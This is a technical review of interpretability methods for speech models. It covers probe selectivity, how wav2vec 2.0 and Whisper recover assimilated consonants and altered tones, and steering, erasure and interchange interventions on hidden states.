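A control task measures how well a probe can learn labels that have no linguistic basis. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Their results for ELMo, a text model, show why this is useful:

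| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any list of words.

For German, a coin toss would decide whether all recordings of *Rad* are labelled /t/ or /d/. If a probe scores 95% on the true labels and 94% on the random ones, its success shows only that it can identify the words. If it scores 95% and 70%, the true labels are easier to learn than an arbitrary list. They could be easier because they follow a pattern in the neighbouring sounds, and selectivity, the gap between the two scores, does not rule this out.

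Control tasks also require the same words in training and testing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) explains that a probe cannot infer the random label of a new word, so it can only perform at chance on held-out words. Selectivity then gives no more information than the ordinary score. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity on some tasks with unseen words exceeded the real probe's score, which can happen only if the control score is negative. A study of *Rad* and *Rat* could use shuffled labels with new recordings of the training words, and test held-out words separately.

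Selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe. Pimentel and colleagues note that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve a control task by returning the label each word had in training. Speech models have no such table, so a probe must first identify the word from the hidden state. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes used an untrained network instead of a trained one. In HuBERT, words are easiest to identify in layers 9 and 10, so random labels should be easiest to learn there too. Low selectivity in those layers would therefore not show that the underlying feature is missing.

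### Limits on the probe

A linear probe can still memorise a short word list. In a space of *n* dimensions, a linear boundary can divide *n* + 1 points in every possible way, unless they all lie in one hyperplane. The smaller HuBERT has 768 dimensions, so a linear probe could fit any assignment of /t/ and /d/ to the average vectors of 769 words. German has far fewer pairs like *Rad* and *Rat*. Keeping 16 principal components, as in the aspiration study, would lower the limit to 17 words.

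Hewitt and Liang also made probes more selective by training them on fewer examples or penalising large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Hewitt and Liang also limited how many independent directions a linear probe could use, but this cannot help with /t/ and /d/, because a linear probe that chooses between two answers already uses only one direction.

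A simple probe can miss a feature that the network represents in a more complicated way, so comparing probes of different sizes is useful. Tanibata and colleagues used a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units to read phonemes from HuBERT, then repeated the test without the hidden layer. Both probes did best at layer 5 in the first stage of training and layer 9 in the second, so the hidden layer did not cause the shift. However, even the smallest probe can read information about the word or neighbouring sounds if the network represents that information in a simple form.

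### Untrained networks and other languages

Probes can extract considerable information from untrained networks. In de Heer Kloots and Zuidema's study, probes distinguished [l] from [r] in ordinary English words with 62–71% accuracy in untrained networks and 90–99% in trained ones.

In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) tested three speech networks and found that the untrained baseline depends on the architecture. In a recurrent network, which processes frames in order and carries information forward, probes on single frames identified phonemes almost as well before training as after. Training had a much clearer effect in a transformer. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this difference to how untrained layers use context. Recurrent layers mix in nearby context, while transformer layers mix in the whole recording at once. The untrained network should therefore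 have the same architecture as the one under study.

Averaging over the whole utterance separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than single frames did, and Chrupała and colleagues recommend using both. For a neutralised consonant, though, averaging would reintroduce information from the neighbouring sounds and the rest of the word.

An untrained network cannot rule out the two main confounds, because networks also learn to recognise words and use context during training. A model trained on a different language is a better control for known words. An English HuBERT is unlikely to have learned *Rad* or *Räder*, but it can still detect acoustic traces and neighbouring sounds. If it separates *Rad* from *Rat* as well as a German HuBERT does, there is no reason to think the German model stores a /d/. If the German model does better, the advantage could still come from having learned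 the words. The comparison may also be too strict, because English distinguishes final /d/ from /t/, as in *bad* and *bat*, and an English model might be unusually sensitive to small differences in vowel length.

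## How speech recognisers recover altered consonants and tones

A recogniser produces text, so its transcription shows how it has treated an altered sound. Place assimilation in English is a good test. Speakers often pronounce *clean pan* as *clea[m] pan* because the /n/, normally a tongue-tip sound, takes on the lip position of the following [p]. Listeners who still hear *clean* are compensating, which means using context to recover the sound the speaker intended.

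In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) tested whether wav2vec 2.0 also compensates for assimilation. They used the smaller version of the model, fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks, and compared two kinds of context. The [m] in *clea[m] pan* could come from an underlying /n/, because a following [p] can turn /n/ into [m], but the [m] in *clea[m] spoon* could not, because [s] has no such effect. A recogniser that only picked the nearest real word would write *clean* equally often in both contexts, since *cleam* is not a word. One that had learned where assimilation happens would write *clean* more often before *pan*.

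### Sixteen altered words

The recordings came from an experiment with human listeners by Darcy and colleagues (2009). There are 144 of them, covering 16 words, each combined with three following words and three carrier sentences. Of these, 48 are licensed, 48 unlicensed and 48 unaltered, such as *clea[n] fork*. Besides /n/, the altered consonants include the /d/ of *ba[b] beer* and the /t/ of *grea[k] cruise*. The speaker made each change complete so that no trace of the original consonant would remain.

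The model wrote the underlying consonant in about 40% of the unlicensed recordings and 75% of the licensed ones. The transcripts that Pouw and colleagues list show how much this varied between words:

| Words | Underlying consonant written, licensed | Underlying consonant written, unlicensed |
|---|---|---|
| *clean*, *own*, *green* | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| *tan*, *plain*, *sad* | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The other ten | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
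| All sixteen | 36 of 48 | 19 of 48 |

The following sound made no difference for six of the words, so the whole effect comes from the other ten, where it is fairly consistent. Eight of these had a higher rate in the licensed context, two had the same rate in both contexts, and none had a lower rate. If context did not matter, all eight differences would be in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

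Word-pair frequency explains part of the pattern. The more often a pair occurred in the fine-tuning text, the higher the probability the model assigned to the underlying consonant (a rank correlation of 0.40). But the model transcribed *ma[b] brother* correctly all three times, although *mad brother* never occurred in that text. It also wrote *greak match* for *great match* in two of three recordings, although *great match* occurred about 40 times.

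Some of the errors also suggest that the model is biased towards real words. It sometimes transcribed *we[p]* as *wept*, and it always transcribed *plai[ŋ]* as *playing*. Pouw and colleagues point out that the model may instead have learned that speakers weaken the [t] of *wept* and the second vowel of *playing*, and have undone the wrong change.

The 26 Americans in the original experiment compensated less often than the model. However, they heard the word on its own before deciding whether it occurred in the sentence, which may have made them more alert to the altered consonant.

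### When the altered form is also a word

A model cannot use word knowledge to correct *ru[m]* in "I think a quick ru[m] picks you up", because both *rum* and *run* are words. Pouw and colleagues recorded 38 such sentences, based on a 2001 experiment by Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, along with unlicensed versions like "I think a quick ru[m] does you good". The model mostly wrote *rum*. It again compensated more in licensed contexts, but the difference was smaller and the rates were much lower than for non-words.

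A recogniser that writes *rum* may still be compensating. Before the [p] of *picks*, the [m] could be an underlying /n/, but it probably isn't, because most speakers who say [rʌm] mean *rum*. Even a recogniser that represented underlying forms perfectly would need some other reason to prefer *run*.

To provide such a reason, the researchers put a sentence in front: "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity." The compensation rate stayed the same, as it did after an unrelated sentence. The average probability of the underlying consonant was 0.14 with the helpful sentence and 0.17 without it. These results show no sign of an effect, but the probabilities varied widely between sentences (standard deviation 0.30), so the experiment could have missed a modest one.

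People use the meaning of a sentence to recover an altered consonant. In Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson's experiment, 83 British listeners heard a sentence up to the critical word and then judged whether a string of letters on a screen was a word. When the sentence's meaning favoured *run*, hearing *ru[m]* sped up their response to *run* by 20 milliseconds if the next sound could have changed an /n/ to [m], but not otherwise.

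Pouw and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 is unaffected by the preceding sentence because its training rewards predictions about single frames, which rarely depend on what someone said several seconds earlier. They briefly tested Whisper, whose decoder predicts each piece of text from the text so far. Whisper compensated more often overall, but the preceding sentence still had no effect.

Meaning can override sound in Whisper when the helpful words are closer to the word being recognised. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) generated 700 recordings in which a synthetic voice says an unlikely word that resembles a likelier one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper transcribed the likelier word in 153 of them (22%). Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a large language model to the same audio encoder, did so in 251 (36%). The larger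 language model probably explains the increase, though Glazer and colleagues found that some of Whisper's bias arises in the encoder. The sentences were designed to cause errors, and [l] is not an assimilated [r], so the results show that a recogniser can favour a plausible word, but not that it takes into account whether assimilation could have produced the sound.

### From [m] to /n/ across the layers

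To find where in the network compensation happens, Pouw and colleagues trained six linear probes at each transformer layer, one for each pair of consonants, such as /n/ and /m/. They trained the probes on frames from TIMIT, where /n/ and /m/ normally sound different, so applying them to *clea[m] pan* makes them transfer probes. They took the hidden state of the first frame for which the recogniser had written the consonant's letter. They then grouped the altered recordings by whether the transcript had the underlying consonant or the surface one.

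When the model wrote *m*, the probes favoured /m/ at every layer. When it wrote *n*, they favoured /m/ in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the later ones. For unaltered recordings such as *clea[n] fork*, they favoured /n/ throughout. The results for stops were similar. Pouw and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers identify the pronounced sound and the later ones use context to infer the underlying phoneme.

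This inference has a weakness, because the researchers sorted the recordings by the output that the last layer produces. The recogniser gives each letter a score that is a weighted sum of the last hidden state *h*, and it prefers *n* to *m* when

(*w*ₙ − *w*ₘ)·*h* + (*b*ₙ − *b*ₘ) > 0

where *w* and *b* are the weights and constant for each letter. In ordinary speech the model writes almost every /n/ as *n* and almost every /m/ as *m*, so a probe trained on that layer will probably find a direction close to *w*ₙ − *w*ₘ. Its answer then has to agree with the transcript. A late shift towards /n/ may therefore reflect only that the network is about to write the letter *n*.

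Older evidence suggests that the top layers of recognisers retain spelling better than sound. *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) probed a recogniser trained to write characters. Probe accuracy fell between the last two layers for both phonemes and letters, but the relative drop was smaller for letters in all three datasets. In recordings of TED talks, for example, it was 5.05% for letters and 6.36% for phonemes. The difference is small, and English letters and phonemes overlap so much that they are hard to separate.

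The result for the early layers is more reliable. If the recordings transcribed with *n* had contained a more [n]-like sound, the early probes should have separated them from the others. They classified both groups as /m/, so it is less likely that the model was just relying on an acoustic trace.

Pouw and colleagues also probed the version of wav2vec 2.0 trained without transcripts. Its pattern was similar up to the final layers, where the curves for the different groups converged instead of moving apart. The separation in the last layers therefore seems to depend on training with letters. Despite this convergence, the pretrained network could represent underlying consonants in an earlier layer, before its last layers return to the detail needed to predict masked audio. A better test would sort the recordings by context, comparing *clea[m] pan* with *clea[m] spoon* regardless of transcript.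 It would also include words that really end in /m/, as in *cream pan*, to check that a following [p] does not shift every [m] towards /n/.

*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* may not supply the missing evidence from a network trained without letters. When speakers of African American English drop a final stop, words with underlying /nt/ and /nd/ both end in [n]. Probes trained on that [n] classified full pronunciations as /nt/ or /nd/, with peak accuracies of about 93.5% for pretrained wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper. But the probes may have learned which words end in /nt/, because the researchers separated speakers between training and testing but allowed the same words in both, with up to 100 recordings of each word. Accuracy peaked around layer 9, near layers 7 and 8, where Huo and Dunbar found that wav2vec 2.0 encodes word identity. Shuffling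 the labels reduced accuracy to 46–53%, but the researchers shuffled them by recording, not by word as Hewitt and Liang did, so this does not rule out word recognition.

### *Thi[m] packet* and *thi[m] leaflet*

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's internal activity on one input with the activity from another, to see whether the output changes. Pouw and colleagues chose two recordings, *thi[m] packet* and *thi[m] leaflet*, which the model had transcribed as *thin packet* and *thim leaflet*. They then ran the model on *thi[m] leaflet* again, each time replacing one component's output with its output for *thi[m] packet*, and checked whether *thim* became *thin*.

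Each of the twelve transformer layers has twelve attention heads, which copy information between frames, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each frame separately. The researchers tested all 156 components at six positions: a single frame, a seven-frame stretch around it, and the whole word, in both *thi[m]* and the word after it.

| Component replaced | Position where replacement produced *thin* | Position where it did not |
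|---|---|---|
| MLPs in layers 1–5 | The seven frames around the [l] or [p] | A single frame of that consonant |
| MLPs in layers 6–12 | *thi[m]* | The following word |
| Head 3 in layer 4, head 2 in layer 5 | *thi[m]* | The following word |

Replacing the early MLP outputs for the whole of *leaflet* had no more effect than replacing them around its first consonant. The model therefore seems to have relied on the [p] rather than on recognising the word *packet*.

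An MLP cannot move information between frames, so another component must carry the cue from the [p] back to the [m], and the two attention heads are good candidates. When the researchers replaced only the information these heads had copied from the frames around the [l] with what they had copied from around the [p], *thim* also changed to *thin*. The cue had apparently reached the frames of *thi[m]* by layer 6, which would explain why later replacements worked only there.

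Pouw and colleagues repeated the analysis on several other examples. Early MLPs again mattered at the following consonant and later ones at the altered consonant. Which attention heads mattered varied between examples, so the two that mattered for *thi[m] packet* are not a general mechanism for assimilation. The researchers replaced components only one at a time and did not measure how they work together.

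The choice of example further limits the finding. Only one of the three carrier sentences produced *thin* before *packet* and *thim* before *leaflet*. In another, the model wrote *thin* both times, and in the third it wrote *thim packet* and *then leaflet*. A following [p] was neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to write *n*, even in this one word. The intervention explains why two particular transcripts differed, but something else in the carrier sentence or the recording must also have mattered.

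The swap shows that the following consonant affects which letter the model writes, while comparing transcripts can only suggest this. It does not isolate a state that stands for /n/. The model could infer an underlying /n/ and then spell it, or it could go straight from "[m] before [p], in something like *thin*" to the letter *n*, and both would respond to the swap in the same way. The word *thi[m]* was also the same in both recordings, so the experiment cannot show how much the spelling depended on *thim* not being a word. Repeating it with *slim packet* and *slim leaflet* would help, because a model that combined the context with information about which words exist should keep writing *slim*.

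### Mandarin tones in context

Research on Mandarin casts doubt on whether self-supervised training alone teaches a network to compensate for coarticulation, the influence of neighbouring sounds on how a speaker produces a sound. Mandarin distinguishes words by pitch. Tone 3 is usually low and falling, and tone 4 starts high and falls. After a syllable that ends high, tone 3 also starts high, which makes it more like tone 4. The two tones remain distinct, so this is not full neutralisation. A network that compensated for this shift in pitch would be using context to interpret pitch, without necessarily storing an underlying tone.

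Human listeners compensate for tonal context. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) adapts for networks an experiment in which people heard syllables from a 14-step series between tone 4 and tone 3. They chose tone 3 more often when the preceding syllable ended high, and tone 4 more often when it ended low. When there was no preceding syllable, their answers fell in between.

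Kirby and colleagues made about 13,700 such series from recordings of forty speakers, or roughly 192,000 stimuli. They compared two versions of wav2vec 2.0, one pretrained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts and the other also fine-tuned on 178 hours with transcripts. Their first measure, taken from de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, needs no labelled training data:

sim(X, T4) = 1 − D(X, T4) / (D(X, T4) + D(X, T3))

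X is the average hidden state for the syllable, T4 and T3 are the averages for the two ends of the same series, and D is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two vectors. A score of 0.5 means X is equally close to both ends.

The pretrained network showed no compensation on this measure at any layer. After fine-tuning, ambiguous syllables moved towards tone 3 when they followed tone 1, but the shift was small. Tone 2 patterned with tone 4 in the network, whereas human listeners treat tones 1 and 2 alike because both end high.

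This measure cannot detect every kind of compensation, because its reference points come from the same series and context as X. If a preceding high tone moved the hidden states for all 14 steps by the same amount towards tone 3, the reference points would move too, and the score would hardly change. A probe would detect the move because its boundary between the tones is fixed.

Kirby and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary tone 3 and tone 4 syllables taken from whole utterances. The probes showed some compensation for context in both networks, and layer 8 of the fine-tuned network came closest to human listeners. However, the convolutional output already showed a mild effect of context, even though each frame there reflects only about 25 milliseconds of sound, too little to include the previous syllable. The syllables for each context came from different recordings, so other differences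 between them may have contributed to the effect.

The clearest failure came when the syllables had no context. People's answers switch from tone 4 to tone 3 as the pitch changes from one to the other, but the probes' outputs did not switch properly at any layer of either network. In the fine-tuned network, the probes strongly favoured tone 4 regardless of pitch. Kirby and colleagues infer that the network relies on broad context instead of storing a tone category that context then adjusts.

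Their probes may have been unsuited to isolated syllables, as they acknowledge. Every training example came from the middle of a longer recording, and hidden states for a lone syllable could differ in many ways unrelated to tone. Many speakers also end an isolated tone 3 with a rise, which the stimuli lacked. Training the probes on some isolated syllables would show whether the network represents their tone in a different form or not at all.

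Earlier work had found tone in pretrained networks, but a network can make tones easy to tell apart in natural speech without compensating for context by adjusting the boundary between them. In *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024) could read Mandarin tone best from the middle third of the network. In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning made tone easier to read from a Mandarin network and harder to read from an English one. These results are consistent with those of Kirby and colleagues, whose probes reached up to 99% accuracy on natural speech.

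Shen, Watkins and colleagues could also have tested real neutralisation with their data. They labelled every syllable with its dictionary tone, so a tone 3 that changes to tone 2 before another tone 3 was still labelled tone 3. Their overall accuracy combines these changed syllables with all the others. Scoring the changed syllables separately, with a probe trained only on unchanged ones, would show whether the network treats them as tone 2 or tone 3.

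### Why [l] and [r] gave a different result

Using the same similarity measure, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema found the bias towards [r] after [t] and [l] after [s] even in an English network that had only been pretrained. They took the [t] and [s] from synthetic versions of *tizz* and *sizz*, so neither consonant could carry a trace of a following [l] or [r]. The bias was strongest for the most ambiguous sounds, as it tends to be in people.

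De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also tested whether the recogniser could turn the bias into letters, by feeding hidden states from earlier layers directly into its output layer. In the larger version of wav2vec 2.0, the results differed from those of the similarity measure and the probes. They suggest that the pretrained network may already contain the information, and that fine-tuning converts it into a form suitable for spelling. If so, the bias cannot just be the letter the recogniser is about to write.

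Kirby and colleagues suggest that the results differ because pitch is harder to interpret than the acoustic difference between [l] and [r]. A high starting pitch can result from the speaker's voice, the intonation of the sentence or nearby consonants, not just the previous tone. The stimuli also differed, since de Heer Kloots and Zuidema used only two synthetic voices. They call their experiments exploratory and caution against general conclusions.

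The two tasks also require different knowledge. English words often begin with *tr* and never with *tl*, so a network that predicts masked sounds can learn directly to predict [r] after [t]. In Mandarin, a preceding tone 1 changes how tone 3 sounds but need not make tone 3 more likely, so the network has to account for the change in sound. A network could therefore learn which sounds follow each other without learning to undo the effect of one sound on another. Recovering the /n/ of *clea[m] pan* is closer to the Mandarin task, because the listener has to work back from an altered sound.

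### Tone sandhi in Taiwanese Hokkien

In Taiwanese Hokkien, some tones merge. Each syllable has a citation tone, the one given in dictionaries, which speakers use only at the end of a phrase. Everywhere else the syllable takes a different tone, a change known as tone sandhi. Citation tones 1 and 5, for example, often both become tone 7. A recogniser that writes Chinese characters has to identify the word the speaker meant, even though the tone no longer distinguishes it from some other words.

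Sung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *T-SANDHI*, adapted Whisper to Hokkien and compared its character errors on the two kinds of syllable:

| Whisper version | Errors on syllables with a changed tone | Errors on syllables with the citation tone |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 15.27% | 17.21% |
| Medium | 13.39% | 15.21% |
| Large | 12.75% | 14.19% |

The changed syllables were slightly easier to recognise at every size, although earlier research had treated sandhi as a major source of errors. Sung and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since about 87% of syllables in continuous speech have a changed tone. They also suggest the model confuses citation tones with identical tones produced by sandhi.

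But the comparison does not hold the words constant. Citation tones occur at the ends of phrases, where different words are common and no later word in the phrase can provide context. The researchers also derived the changed tones from the text by rule, without checking how each speaker had pronounced them. And Whisper can often choose the right character by recognising the whole word, without representing its citation tone.

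One of the adapted small model's mistakes looks like a failure to undo sandhi. The word *tian-tò* 'unexpectedly' has citation tones 1 and 3, which become 7 and 2 in the phrase. The model wrote two unrelated characters whose citation tones are 7 and 2, so it apparently treated the surface tones as citation tones.

Sung and colleagues reduced such errors by adding two outputs to the audio encoder, one trained to predict the citation syllable and the other the surface tone, and feeding both predictions back into the recogniser. The small model's error rate fell from 16.30% to 14.30%. Without the citation output, it was 15.44%, even though the model then identified surface tones slightly better. Explicit information about the citation form therefore helped, perhaps because the original model lacked some of that information or held it in a form its decoder used poorly.

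A learned weight controlled how much each prediction contributed at each frame. In the one utterance that Sung and colleagues plot, the model gave the surface tone almost no weight inside the phrase but relied on it at the end, where the surface and citation tones match. This is what one would expect from a model that had learned where sandhi applies, though a single utterance is little evidence. *Probing the phonetic and phonological knowledge of tones in Mandarin TTS models* (2019) found that speech synthesis systems had difficulty with a similar rule. They reproduced gradual coarticulation well but not the categorical change of tone 3.

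A more direct test would compare Whisper's error rate on syllables whose tones merge with its error rate on equally common syllables whose changed tones stay distinct. If Whisper makes more errors on the merged syllables, it is losing information that context does not fully replace. If the error rates are equal, context is making up for the merger, and the next step would be to probe the encoder for tone 1 and tone 5 on words excluded from the probe's training data.

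## Changing hidden states to test whether a feature is used

A probe might detect an underlying /d/ in a recogniser's hidden states for *Rad* even if the recogniser doesn't use that information to produce its letters. Researchers test whether it does by changing the hidden states and seeing how the output changes.

### How a network can carry a feature it never uses

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron, with the value −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original, although a probe can read the subject's gender perfectly from the added neuron.

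The last layer of an ordinary network can hold unused information too. As with *n* and *m* in *clea[m] pan*, a recogniser's choice between *d* and *t* depends on the last hidden state *h* only through (*w*_d − *w*_t)·*h*. Any part of *h* at right angles to *w*_d − *w*_t has no effect on this choice, however much a probe can learn from it. In earlier layers the same part might still matter, because later layers can turn it into something that affects the score.

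### Adding a direction

The simplest edit pushes a hidden state from one category towards the other, as Choi and colleagues did when they added their voicing vector to consonants. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ as the average states for the two categories, the edit is

*d* = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The rest of the network then runs as usual from *h*′. If the network uses the feature, a positive α should shift the output towards the first category and a negative α towards the second.

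Adding a random vector of the same length as *d* tests whether any change of that size would have had this effect. Random vectors are a lenient control because most of them point in directions where the network's states hardly vary. A stricter control is to shuffle the category labels across words, recompute *d* and rescale it to the original length.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used this method on four audio-language models, which feed recorded speech into a large language model that answers in text. They studied prosody, meaning the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. In one set of recordings, sentences such as "He is on the lilo" were questions or statements depending on intonation. In two other sets, actors said the same sentences with different emotions.

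The test for whether a model held the category used the hidden state at each layer just before the model answered. It applied the model's output layer to each of these states and compared the scores of words like "question" and "statement". In eight of eleven combinations of model and recordings, the best layer separated the categories well (0.81 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance).

They then measured how much of this reached the answer, by comparing the audio with two text inputs: the transcript alone, and the transcript with a note such as "(asking a question)". The share recovered is

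(score with audio − score with transcript) / (score with note − score with transcript)

For questions, three models recovered 30–36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing and answered "statement" every time, although its hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly.

Adding *d* at the best layer moved the models' preferences in the predicted direction in all 18 cases tested. The share of questions for which each model preferred "question" changed as follows:

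| Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.138 | 0.738 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Phi-4 | 0.015 | 0.092 | 0.369 | 1.000 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.354 | 0.692 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "question" would also reach 1.000. Large edits pushed examples of the opposite category over the boundary, and Peng and Nuchged describe the effect as a bias towards one answer. They also chose the best layer, which was late in the network, because the output layer could already decode the category there. Adding *d* may therefore do little more than raise the score of the word "question".

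DeSTA's result depended on the kind of edit. Adding *d* raised its log-odds for "question" by 0.29 per unit of α, while replacing a statement's whole state with the state for a matching question raised them by 7.15. On average, such a replacement changes the state by roughly *d*, so if the later layers responded linearly, the two edits would have had similar effects. A weak response to the average direction is therefore not good evidence that a model doesn't use a feature.

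### Erasing a direction

Erasure removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a feature's direction. If *u* is that direction, with length 1, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*

Every state is now zero along *u*, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell the categories apart. If a recogniser relied on *u* for voicing, its choice between *d* and *t* in words like *Rad* and *Rat* should fall to chance while the rest of the transcription stays accurate. Erasing random directions shows how much erasure alone reduces accuracy.

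Zero may be a value the network never meets. Suppose the states have the value 10 along *u* for /t/ and 12 for /d/. Setting both to zero removes the contrast, but it also moves every state far from its usual place, and errors could result from that alone. Setting both to the average, 11, removes the contrast with much less disturbance:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h* − 11)*u*

Erasing a direction tests whether the network needs it, not whether it can control the output. Sutter and colleagues found two directions in the language model Llama 3.1 that seemed to control whether it carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. Erasing both lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after erasing random pairs of directions. The model apparently did not need them, although later layers can sometimes compensate for missing information. A second copy of the feature elsewhere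 in the hidden state would also hide the effect, so training a new probe after the erasure is a useful way to check for one.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

An interchange intervention takes its replacement values from another real input, as Pouw and colleagues did with *thi[m] packet* and *thi[m] leaflet*. In its general form it tests a hypothesis written as a small algorithm, such as "store the voicing of the final consonant, then use it to choose the consonant of the inflected form". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains the principle: a network matches an algorithm if the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, so that corresponding changes have corresponding effects. For a German model that produces inflected forms, the steps would be:

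1. Run the model on a source word, *Hund*, and record the hidden state *h*_s.
2. Run it on a base word, *bunt*, up to the same layer, which gives *h*_b.
3. Replace only the part of *h*_b in a chosen subspace S, a set of directions thought to hold voicing: *h*′ = *h*_b + P_S(*h*_s − *h*_b). Here P_S keeps the part of a vector that lies in S and discards the rest.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction. The inflected form of *bunt* should change from *bunte* to *bunde*, not to *Hunde*.

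Interchange accuracy is the share of word pairs that give the predicted output. Swapping from a source with the same voicing should not change the output, and swapping a random subspace with the same number of dimensions shows how often an arbitrary swap changes it. The researcher can fix S in advance or learn it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the hidden state until swapping some of the rotated coordinates produces the predicted outputs.

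Combining parts of two real hidden states may give a state that the network never produces itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a circle of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, at a distance of *r*√2 from the centre. The paper reports similar departures from the usual states in real networks, with both average-difference edits and alignment search. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate and that happens to produce the predicted output.

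One way to detect such states is to measure their distance from the average μ, taking into account how the network's states normally vary (their covariance Σ):

D = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags edited states with D above 2 by default. That threshold would be far too low for a whole HuBERT state, because points from a 768-dimensional normal distribution typically have a D of about 28. A speech study should set its threshold using real states that it did not use to estimate μ and Σ. It should also check states edited with large values of α this way. When Phi-4 reached 1.000 on questions, the added vector was about half as long as the hidden state.

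### Emotion inside and outside the readout

In a second study, *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used swaps to compare information that a model's output layer can read directly with information that only a probe can recover. They asked five models to identify a speaker's emotion by choosing one of four letters. Across two sets of recordings, the models' average accuracy was 47.4%, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was 75.2% accurate.

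They defined the readout as the four-dimensional space spanned by the output weights of the answer letters. Outside it, they used emotion labels to find the four directions that best separated the emotions. They then swapped each space between recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, and counted how often the answer changed. Four of the ten combinations of model and recordings show the range of results:

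| Model and recordings | Readout | Emotion directions outside it | Random directions outside it | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 33.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 11.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4, CREMA-D | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 27.4% |
| Kimi-Audio, VESUS | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 31.4% |

Swapping the outside directions changed answers at most 2.1 percentage points more often than the random swap did, and less often for Phi-4 on CREMA-D. Yet in Phi-4, a probe restricted to three of those directions identified the emotion with 66.8% accuracy, compared with 34.2% for a three-dimensional version of the readout. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the outside swap had far less effect than the readout swap even though it altered the state 2.23 times as much.

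Models also use directions outside the readout. In Audio-Flamingo-3, swapping the whole state changed 88.3% of answers and swapping the readout changed only 11.8%, so most of the effect must have involved other directions. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that emotion could be spread over more directions than they swapped. The result also depends on the layer. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the outside directions had their strongest effect at layer 20, where they moved answers towards the other recording's emotion as often as the readout did. Late in a network, an advantage for the readout is almost guaranteed, because its directions set the answers' scores.

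### Editing one phoneme

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, edited a single phoneme in a network that repeats English words. The network receives phoneme symbols, not audio. An encoder reads them one at a time into a state of 256 numbers, from which a decoder produces the whole word. To change *plant* into *plint*, the researchers edited the encoder's final state *z*:

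*z*′ = *z* + φ(*p*) ⊙ (*x*_new − *x*_old)

Here *x*_old and *x*_new are vectors for the old and new phonemes, *p* is the position in the word, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function φ controls how the change enters the state at each position. In the most successful simple formula the researchers tested, the change shrinks and rotates as *p* increases. They trained φ and the phoneme vectors but left the decoder unchanged.

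An edit counted as successful only if the decoder produced the entire target sequence, with one phoneme changed and the others preserved. Edits that turned a real word into an invented one succeeded 72.3% of the time, and edits in the other direction succeeded 92.7% of the time. Excluding invented words with three-phoneme sequences that never occurred in the training words raised the first figure to about 87%. Some failures therefore probably happened because the decoder had difficulty with un-English words, not because the state lacked the phoneme.

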